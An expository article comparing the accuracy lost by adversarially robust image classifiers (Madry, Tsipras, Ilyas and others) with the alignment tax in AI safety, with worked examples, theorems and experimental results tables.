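# The accuracy cost of holding AI systems to features people endorse, compared with the alignment tax

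## The two costs being compared: lost accuracy and the alignment tax

Machine-learning systems find patterns in data that help them predict, including some that no person would recognise. For example, a photograph's pixel values can contain faint regularities that people can't see but that still indicate what the photograph shows. Developers can train a system to ignore such regularities and rely on features that people endorse. Systems trained this way are often less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the difference is the accuracy cost of the restriction.

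Researchers in AI safety use a similar idea, the alignment tax, which is what developers give up to have a system that does what people want instead of one that may not. If the two costs have the same source, then experiments on small image classifiers, which are easy to repeat and measure exactly, are evidence about far more capable systems. Otherwise, the two costs may be alike only in that both are calculated by subtracting one score from another.

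### Classifiers, features and accuracy

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "truck". Its input is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of these numbers. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ, which are its internal numbers, to lower a loss L(x, y; θ). The loss is high when the classifier gives a low probability to the correct label y of picture x. Developers then test the classifier on pictures that were not used in training. Its standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly.

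A feature is any function of the input that a model can use to predict the label, such as pointed ears or a weak statistical pattern spread over a thousand pixels. Human-endorsed features are those that people recognise and accept as a reason for the prediction. Ordinary training does not favour them, because any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, whether or not people would endorse it.

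*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, gave the first sign of trouble with this arrangement. They found that changes to a picture too faint to see could switch a network's prediction almost at will, and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples. They had expected networks to tolerate small changes, because a small change cannot turn one kind of object into another. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted change and makes the network give a wrong output.

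*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how changes too small to see in a picture can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If every input number moves by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. The change to each pixel stays at ε however large the picture is, but the change in the total grows with the number of pixels.

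### A human judgement written into training

A classifier's robustness is defined relative to a perturbation set, Δ, which contains the changes an adversary may make to an input. Δ usually includes every change that alters each pixel by at most ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst change in Δ. Researchers look for that change with a search algorithm that may miss it, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but a change in Δ can make it predict the wrong label.

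Adversarial training puts the perturbation set inside the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

For each training picture x, the inner maximization finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on the altered pictures. The two steps alternate because a change that fooled the classifier before an update may not fool it afterward. To find δ, Mądry and colleagues started at a random point in Δ, the set of allowed changes, computed which direction of change in the pixels would raise the loss, took a small step that way, and moved the result back into Δ if it fell outside. For CIFAR-10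 they took seven such steps for each picture, with ε = 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

Their network reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, an accuracy cost of roughly 7.9 points. After adversarial training, its robust accuracy was 45.8% against the strongest attack they tried. The 7.9-point figure is approximate because the accuracy cost compares the best unconstrained model with the constrained one at stated data and compute, and adversarial training used much more compute. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, standard accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%.

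The label y in the formula stays the same when x becomes x + δ. No person labels the altered pictures; instead, as Goodfellow and colleagues put it, a heuristic labeller "copies labels from nearby points". The human judgement therefore lies in the choice of ε, which must be small enough that people would still give the altered picture the same label. Goodfellow and colleagues defended their choice on the grounds that MNIST pixels are roughly "ink" or "no ink", so people can still easily identify a digit after a moderate change to each pixel. Mądry and colleagues likewise chose their set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity between images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe the set as encoding a prior for human perception.

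The judgement can be a bad one. An adversary who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier can label reliably. A slight rotation doesn't matter to people looking at the picture, but it can change many pixels by far more than ε and so fall outside the usual set. A robust classifier may also use features that people don't endorse, because the set specifies only which changes should not matter. For example, a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them may be robust to small pixel changes, but few people would accept the water as a reason for calling something a boat.

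### The expectation before 2018

If the changes in Δ do not matter, a classifier that ignores them has learned something true about its task and should also do better on ordinary pictures. Developers already relied on this reasoning in data augmentation, which adds flipped or cropped copies of training pictures under their old labels. Adversarial training seemed a stronger version of this, since it supplies the most confusing copy every time. Looking back on this view, Tsipras and colleagues called adversarial training the "ultimate" form of data augmentation.

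Several experiments found that adversarial training could improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on a test set of 10,000. The gain was bigger for a larger network, which overfitted (fitted accidents of its training data) without adversarial training. Its error fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.782% over five runs. *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (2015) reports that in CIFAR-10 experiments the method worked much like dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training. In *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017) perturbed a network's intermediate layers explicitly to improve ordinary test performance, and it did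 improve. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) gave a rationale in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. They argued that most natural systems respond smoothly to their inputs, so a model that changes its answer abruptly is probably wrong about the world.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, however, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) moved from small datasets to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, and found that adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which narrows the gap between errors on training data and errors on new data but increases training errors. This trade is worthwhile when there are few examples, because the gap is then wide. The best ImageNet models of the time still made many mistakes on their training images, so they had less to gain and more to lose. Goodfellow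 and colleagues had noted in 2014 that adversarial training makes an underfitting model worse.

A loss of 0.8 points could easily be put down to tuning, and Kurakin and colleagues still recommended the method. The loss was probably small partly because the method added little robustness. They trained against single-step attacks, and a multi-step attack at their largest ε cut the trained network's accuracy to 1.5%. Tsipras and colleagues changed the discussion in 2018 by proving that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

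### The alignment tax

An AI system is aligned, roughly, when it acts as the people it serves intend. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) uses a shorter test, that the system should be helpful, honest and harmless. The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since the cost may be developer time, computing power or lost performance as well as money.

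Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had set out a version of it in 2017, in *aligning adds time*, where the cost was delay. He proposed that a project that builds an advanced AI carefully will take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cuts every corner, if both have the same ideas and similar computing resources. No one had measured such a delay, and Yudkowsky supported his estimate by analogy with space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line.

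Researchers began measuring the alignment tax when they applied the term to language models. Askell and colleagues compared test scores with and without an alignment method. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the term for the drop in benchmark scores that their training caused.

The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. The entry places the likely tax somewhere in between. Askell and colleagues also allow for a negative tax, or alignment "bonus", where the aligned model scores higher than the unaligned one.

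Work from 2026 has a simple formula for this. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}};\,D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}};\,D_{\text{eval}})$$

where Φ is the score on a set of general benchmarks D, first with the parameters from before safety training and then with those from after it. (The Δ here is a difference and has nothing to do with the perturbation set.) A model that scored 70 before and 66 after would have paid 4 points, and a negative result would be a bonus.

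This formula resembles the accuracy cost, except that it doesn't specify how strict the requirement is. A robust classifier's loss is reported with an ε that specifies this. Without such a term, a model could lose 4 points in exchange for a great deal of safety or almost none. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) first fixes a safety target, consisting of an evaluation and a tolerated rate of violations, and then measures the capability lost in reaching it, which makes it a closer match to the classifier case.

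Making a model robust or safe can take more compute, data and money, as well as reduce its accuracy. Adversarial training with seven search steps per picture takes several times as much compute as ordinary training, and Tsipras and colleagues point to evidence that robust models may also need more data. Canale counts the safety-training data or compute needed to reach a target as a separate burden. In *safety tax functions* (2024), the forum writer owencb measures the tax in money, so a developer that spends a tenth as much on safety as on capability pays a 10% tax. Refused requests also count, because even a capable model is no use to someone whose harmless question it declines. Sun and colleagues name refusal calibration, the setting of how readily a model declines, among the possible sources of the tax.

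Developers can make up for some of the lost accuracy by using more compute. When Kurakin and colleagues made their ImageNet network slightly deeper, the adversarially trained version reached 78.1%, close to the 78.4% of the original network with ordinary training. The extra compute recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. A figure for lost accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the data and compute behind it are also reported.

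### What the comparison depends on

| | Accuracy cost of robust training | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|
| What people require | The same label for every change in the perturbation set | Behaviour that is helpful, honest and harmless |
| Point of comparison | The best classifier without the requirement | The same model before alignment, or an unaligned rival |
| Usual measure | Standard accuracy lost, at a stated ε | Benchmark points lost, often at no stated level of safety |
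| Other forms of payment | Compute, data | Compute, data, money, delay, refused requests |
| Likely source of the loss | The classifier may no longer use some predictive features | Training rules out useful behaviour, or disturbs unrelated skills |

Whether results about lost accuracy carry over to the alignment tax depends partly on whether the patterns that people cannot see hold beyond the training data. If they are accidents of one training set, a classifier that ignores them loses no accuracy on new pictures and may gain some, as the early MNIST results suggested. If they also hold in new pictures, banning them discards information. With language models, a benchmark score can also fall after safety training even if nobody has forbidden anything the benchmark tests. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the tax to such interference, in which safety updates disturb parameters that support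 other skills. The argument about invisible patterns doesn't account for this kind of loss.

It also matters whether the requirement itself or the method used to meet it causes the loss, and a single experiment can rarely settle that. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks learned nothing and gave every picture the same label. Larger networks did learn under the same requirement, so testing only the small ones would have greatly overestimated the lost accuracy.

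The last question is whether the loss affects which models customers choose. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid an alignment tax because, they argued, it encourages people to use models that are unaligned but more capable. That follows only if customers notice the missing capability and value it more than what alignment gives them, and raters in their study preferred the aligned models. Whether developers can be persuaded to accept an alignment tax, or must find ways to reduce it, depends heavily on how customers weigh the two. The image experiments offer no evidence on this because they used test sets and did not study customers.

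## 2018: a proof that robustness can cost accuracy

By early 2018, several groups had trained robust image classifiers and lost some standard accuracy. A better training method might have removed the loss. Tsipras and colleagues then described an artificial task, simple enough to solve on paper, in which no training method can remove the loss.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers from which a classifier must predict the label:

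$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The number x₁ is a strong feature, and a classifier that copies it is right with probability p. The other d numbers are weak features. Each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, centred on η when the label is +1 and on −η when it is −1. If η is small, the two curves almost coincide, so one weak feature predicts the label hardly better than a coin toss.

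Suppose that p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 is far more reliable. Averaging leaves the centre at 0.03 and divides the standard deviation by √10,000, or 100, reducing it to 0.01. The centre is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average, which is normally distributed, falls on the wrong side of zero only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that predicts the sign of the average therefore has a standard accuracy of 99.87%, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

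Suppose an adversary can change every number by up to ε = 0.06, which is 2η. When the label is +1, the adversary subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves its centre from 0.03 to −0.03. When the label is −1, the adversary adds 0.06. Either way, the average is now centred three of its standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. Each change is just 6% of a feature's standard deviation, so no single number looks unusual. The classifier fails because 10,000 small changes all push the average the same way, as in the arithmetic Goodfellow and colleagues set out in 2014.

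The strong feature is always +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% on ordinary inputs and 95% under attack. Compared with averaging, its accuracy cost is 4.87 points. (The best unconstrained classifier also gives the strong feature a little weight and reaches about 99.95%, which would make the cost 4.95 points.)

The loss of accuracy depends on how far the adversary can shift each feature. With ε = 0.01, the weak features still have a mean of 0.02, and averaging them is right 97.7% of the time under attack, so there is no reason to give it up. With ε = 0.03, averaging does no better than chance. The more features there are, the smaller the shift an adversary needs. With a million weak features, η = 0.003 gives the same 99.87% accuracy without an attack, and ε = 0.006 is enough to make averaging wrong 99.87% of the time.

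The size of the drop in accuracy also depends on p, which the researchers chose freely. In an early version of the paper, titled *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (2018), they set p to 0.7, so robustness lowered accuracy by about 30 points. In the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues rework the same example with p = 0.9, which gives a drop of about 10 points. The example shows that robustness can lower accuracy, but not by how much it does so for photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, likewise states only that "there are distributions" for which robust classifiers must have lower standard accuracy.

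### The theorem and its proof

A classifier might conceivably combine the two kinds of feature in some clever way and be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. In their model, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an adversary with ε ≥ 2η. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% can have at most 19%.

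The proof uses a single attack, which moves every weak feature by 2η against the true label. This gives the weak features of a positive example exactly the distribution they have in ordinary negative examples, and vice versa. The classifier must choose which to follow when the strong feature indicates one label and the weak features, taken together, indicate the other. On ordinary data, this conflict arises when the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, so the classifier should follow the weak features. Under attack, it arises when the strong feature is right, which happens 95% of the time, so the classifier should follow the strong feature. The inputs look the same in both situations, so the classifier must treat them the same way.

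If the classifier follows the strong feature in a share β of these conflicts, it gets 0.05β of ordinary inputs wrong and 0.95β of attacked inputs right. Each percentage point of standard accuracy it loses this way therefore adds 19 points of robust accuracy. The classifier could also answer against both the strong and the weak features when they agree, but it would lose more standard accuracy than it gained in robust accuracy. A classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs can therefore be right on at most 19δ of attacked ones.

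Robust accuracy also can't exceed standard accuracy, because an adversary can always leave an input unchanged. The two limits meet at 95%, so no classifier in the worked example has higher robust accuracy than the one that copies the strong feature.

Ordinary training doesn't produce that classifier. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a support vector machine, a common classifier that multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results. They assumed slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d, or 0.04 when d is 10,000). Ordinary training gives this classifier more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, because each unit of weight adds η, on average, to the score for the correct label but lets the adversary subtract ε, which is at least twice as large. The classifier then uses only the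 strong feature, and its standard and robust accuracy both equal p.

### Why more data does not help in this model

The proof applies to every possible classifier, regardless of its training data, including one chosen with complete knowledge of the distribution. Unlimited training data would let a developer estimate the weak features perfectly, but the adversary could still reverse them.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues published a different model in the same year, in which too little data is what limits robustness. As Cagnetta and colleagues explain it, every feature is much noisier than in the model above, but its centre is also much further from zero, at a distance of about 1. One training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples proportional to √d, which is on the order of 100 when d is 10,000. The extra examples are necessary because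 a classifier learned from only a few has small errors in all its weights, which an adversary can exploit together. More examples shrink these errors, and a small ε can't reverse the sign of a centre of 1, so with enough data the classifier becomes both accurate and robust.

### Results on real images

To see how the amount of training data affects the loss of accuracy, Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's animal photographs into broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. They varied ε and the number of training images, from small subsets to the full sets. On small subsets, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The gain shrank as the subsets grew, and on the full sets adversarial training usually lowered standard accuracy.

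The artificial task reproduces this pattern. Suppose a classifier ignores the strong feature and weights each weak feature by its average agreement with the label in the training examples. With 100 examples, most of the apparent agreement is accidental, and the classifier is right only about 81% of the time on new inputs. A robust classifier that ignores the weak features is right 95% of the time, so it is better even on ordinary data. With 1,000 examples, the classifier that uses the weak features reaches about 98%, so ignoring them lowers accuracy.

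The table gives results with the full training sets. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are from the 2018 paper, and the figures for Restricted ImageNet and the complete ImageNet are from Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, ε limits the change to each pixel value, as a share of its full range. For the ImageNet rows, ε limits the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes.

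| Data and ε | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy cost (points) | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | −0.05 | 29.45% | 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31% | 98.99% | 0.32 | 0.05% | 92.86% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 1.94 | 0.00% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 2.56 | 0.99% | 69.92% |
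| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 5.66 | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 12.63 | 0.00% | 41.93% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 3.0 | 98.01% | 92.39% | 5.62 | 4.74% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 76.13% | 57.90% | 18.23 | 0.13% | 35.16% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy grows with ε, as expected from the model. At the smallest ε on MNIST, accuracy instead rises by 0.05 points, but that is only five digits in a test set of 10,000. The full ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar, and the loss there is more than three times that on Restricted ImageNet at the same ε. This comparison is less controlled than the others, because Engstrom and colleagues downloaded a pretrained ordinary ImageNet network instead of training one alongside the robust network.

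The drop in accuracy varies between experiments on the same dataset. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues had measured a drop of 7.9 points with a different network, compared with 12.63 here. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reported a drop of 5.1 points on CIFAR-10, from 95.1% to 90.0%. The theorem describes the best possible classifiers, while each of these experiments compares two particular networks, so part of the measured drop may come from the networks and how researchers trained them.

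One such explanation is that the networks are trained only on altered pictures, not ordinary ones. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by filling half of each training batch with unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this raised standard accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell by almost as much, from 41.93% to 37.56%.

A simpler experiment tested the mechanism more directly. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, treating each pixel as a feature. The model implies that a pixel is worth using under attack only if its correlation with the label is at least about ε. The adversarially trained classifier ignored pixels below such a threshold, whereas the ordinary classifier gave weight even to background pixels. The researchers then used ordinary training on only the pixels most correlated with the label. With few enough pixels,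 this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, its standard accuracy rose and its robust accuracy fell.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) extends this reasoning to a wider group of models, in which non-robust features cause the entire trade-off. The gap between standard and robust accuracy can be large only if those features contribute a lot to standard accuracy. The experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a network with two internal representations of each picture, one robust and one fragile. The robust one alone gave 91.1% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the two together gave 95.2%, about the same as ordinary training. But a deep network's features are not single pixels that a researcher can sort by correlation. Direct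 evidence that photographs contain predictive non-robust features came only in 2019.

### What robust classifiers look at

Tsipras and colleagues also found a benefit that people might accept lower accuracy to get. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. Drawn as a picture, the gradient shows which parts of the image a prediction depends on most. The picture looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks it followed the edges and outlines of the object. They had only clipped extreme values and rescaled the gradients.

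They then changed pictures step by step in the direction that raised the loss, going much further than in training (on Restricted ImageNet, an overall change of up to 40, compared with 1). With an ordinary network, the result looked to people like a noisy copy of the original. With a robust network, the picture took on visible traits of another class and could often pass for a member of it. Changing a robust network's answer therefore required changing what a person would see in the picture.

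Engstrom and colleagues found a similar contrast inside the networks. They took two unrelated photographs and altered one until a network's internal description of it nearly matched that of the other. With an ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked almost the same, so the network had nearly identical descriptions of two pictures that look unrelated to a person. With a robust network, the altered photograph came to resemble the other one, even for kinds of object that were absent from the training data.

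Both groups attribute these results to the choice of perturbation set, since training a network to ignore the changes people ignore encourages it to rely on the features people use. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that such gradients also appear with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of an input. The effect is therefore not limited to adversarial training, although its mechanism was still unclear in 2023.

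The evidence comes mostly from looking at pictures, and Tsipras and colleagues called their own experiments exploratory. People may also recognise a shape that they wouldn't accept as a reason for the label, such as the water around a boat.

### The assumption behind the result

The theorem depends on Tsipras and colleagues' stated assumption that no classifier for this task is both robust and very accurate. They built the task that way by making the strong feature wrong 5% of the time and letting small changes reverse every other feature. If another feature predicted the label perfectly and resisted small changes, a classifier could use it to be robust without losing accuracy.

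The theorem can't settle whether photographs contain such a feature, which is an empirical question. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) constructs tasks where an accurate and robust classifier exists but is far more complex than the classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs. In those tasks, the loss comes from searching among classifiers that are too simple. Starting in 2020, other researchers challenged the assumption for real image datasets.

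Tsipras and colleagues argued that human vision may not be a counterexample, even though people recognise objects well and small pixel changes don't fool them. They wrote that there is "no concrete evidence" that people are perfectly accurate and robust on standard datasets. People make many mistakes on image benchmarks, and models already outperformed them on some. The researchers thought it plausible that models do so by using brittle features that people can't perceive, and that robust training lowers accuracy by removing this advantage.

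Even if they are right, human performance limits the unavoidable cost. Suppose people label 94% of a test set correctly and keep doing so under every allowed change. A classifier with at least 94% robust accuracy is then possible in principle, so a robust classifier that scores 87% has lost accuracy for some other reason. Only the part of a model's accuracy above the human level could depend on features that people can't use.

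## 2019: predictive patterns that people cannot see, and whether they are real signal

The 2018 theorem was about an artificial task. In May 2019, several of the same researchers reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) that ordinary photographs also contain non-robust features that predict the label. They trained networks on pictures that looked mislabelled to people, and the networks then labelled ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance.

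How much the lost accuracy matters depends on what those patterns are. A model that doesn't use them loses knowledge if they are facts about cats and trucks that people don't see, but little more than points on one test if they are by-products of one way of training. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, and by 2026 there was good evidence for parts of both views.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

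Ilyas and colleagues measure every feature f as a number, rescaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ \ge\ \rho$$

In other words, f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still does so after the worst change in the perturbation set Δ:

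$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\ y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero and fails the second even with γ = 0.

In the worked example from 2018, where ε was 0.06, the strong feature scores 0.90 on the first measure and 0.84 on the second. The rescaled average of the 10,000 weak features scores 0.95 on the first and −0.95 on the second.

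Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that this definition is too broad, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. For example, one could take a measure of how furry an animal looks and add to it the strength of some faint pattern that never occurs in photographs. The sum predicts "cat" as well as furriness does, but an adversary can reverse the prediction by adding the pattern to an image. Every dataset therefore has useful non-robust features under this definition, and only experiments can show whether any of them are more than a robust feature combined with a pattern that an adversary can exploit.

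### Pictures rebuilt from a robust network's features

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody knows how to delete them directly, so they kept only the features a robust network used. They trained a network adversarially and took the numbers in its second-to-last layer as its features. For each training picture x, they picked another training picture at random, altered it in 1,000 small steps until its features nearly matched those of x, and gave it x's label. Patterns in the starting picture that didn't affect these features remained, but they no longer predicted the label because the starting picture had been chosen at random.

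They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the unaltered test set. As a control, they repeated this with an ordinary network's features. In the table, ε is the maximum overall size of the change to a picture.

| Training pictures | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
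| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network's features | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a partly robust network after researchers removed most non-robust features from the data. A network's fragility therefore depends on its training data as well as on how it learns.

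This robustness was limited, and later tests found less of it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a stronger set of attacks and measured 12.37% robust accuracy for one such classifier when each pixel could change by up to 4/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They suspected that the network trained on the rebuilt pictures had formed new non-robust features from them. To check, they rebuilt the dataset again, using that network's features. The results looked to people like the random starting pictures, as they do with an ordinary network, so choosing the data carefully does not determine which features a network will use.

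### Labels that fit only the invisible changes

The better-known experiment does the opposite and stops the features people endorse from being a guide to the label. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training picture, made a tiny change that led an ordinary network to predict that class, and relabelled the picture to match. A altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, so the new label looks wrong. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

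They chose the new classes in two ways. With random relabelling, a cat picture could get any label, so visible features did not predict the labels. With fixed relabelling, every class got the label of the next one on the list, so all cats were labelled "deer" and all birds "cat". Visible features then predicted the training labels well, but would give the wrong labels on the test.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
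|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In this network's training data, every cat picture was labeled "deer", and bird pictures altered to contain faint cat patterns were labeled "cat". In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the visible features therefore indicated "deer", while patterns people cannot see indicated "cat". The network gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the shifted class, which matched the visible features, only 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the invisible patterns. It also scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the patterns aren't accidents of the usual test pictures.

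The result answers Nakkiran's worry that the original network might detect furriness but also mistake a meaningless pattern for it. If the network had used only such features, the tiny changes would have added the meaningless pattern and left the furriness alone. The new network would then have learned that furry animals are "deer" and failed the test.

The figure of 64.4% for Restricted ImageNet is harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in it are kinds of dog. If the test set has equally many pictures of each class, a classifier that always answers "dog" would score about 58%. However, fixed relabelling gives the dog pictures another label, so a network that always gave the most common training label would not answer "dog".

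Non-robust features also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar data pick up the same patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern affects all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made with a single network. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that scored higher on the ordinary test.

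### Robust training as a blend of two geometries

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case mathematically. Inputs labelled +1 follow a multidimensional bell curve centred on μ, and inputs labelled −1 follow one of the same shape centred on −μ. A matrix Σ describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction. The best classifier labels an input x with the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which gives extra weight to directions with little spread, because even a small difference there is informative.

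Σ therefore defines a measure of distance based on the data, in which a short step counts as long if the data vary little in that direction. The limit on the adversary uses ordinary distance, which treats all directions alike. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a given total spread, an adversary does the least damage when the data spread equally in every direction, so that the two measures match. The classifier becomes more vulnerable as the two measures differ more.

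Robust training still learns the correct μ, but it replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents ordinary distance, and λ is a number that shrinks as ε grows. As ε approaches zero, λ becomes very large and Σᵣ approaches Σ. As ε grows, the identity term dominates, and the classifier depends less on the geometry of the data and more on the geometry people chose.

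Suppose that inputs have a visible direction, with its centre at 2 and a variance of 4, and a faint one, with its centre at 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The faint direction alone gives the right label 97.7% of the time, and the visible one 84.1%. The best classifier uses both and reaches 98.7%, with 40 times as much weight on the faint direction. If λ is set to 10, which corresponds to an adversary who can move inputs by about 0.27, robust training treats the faint direction's variance as 0.137 instead of 0.01. The faint direction then gets only about three times as much weight as the visible one. Because the classifier treats a reliable signal as a noisy one, its standard accuracy drops by 8.5 points to 90.2%, while its robust accuracy rises from 42.9% to 80.5%.

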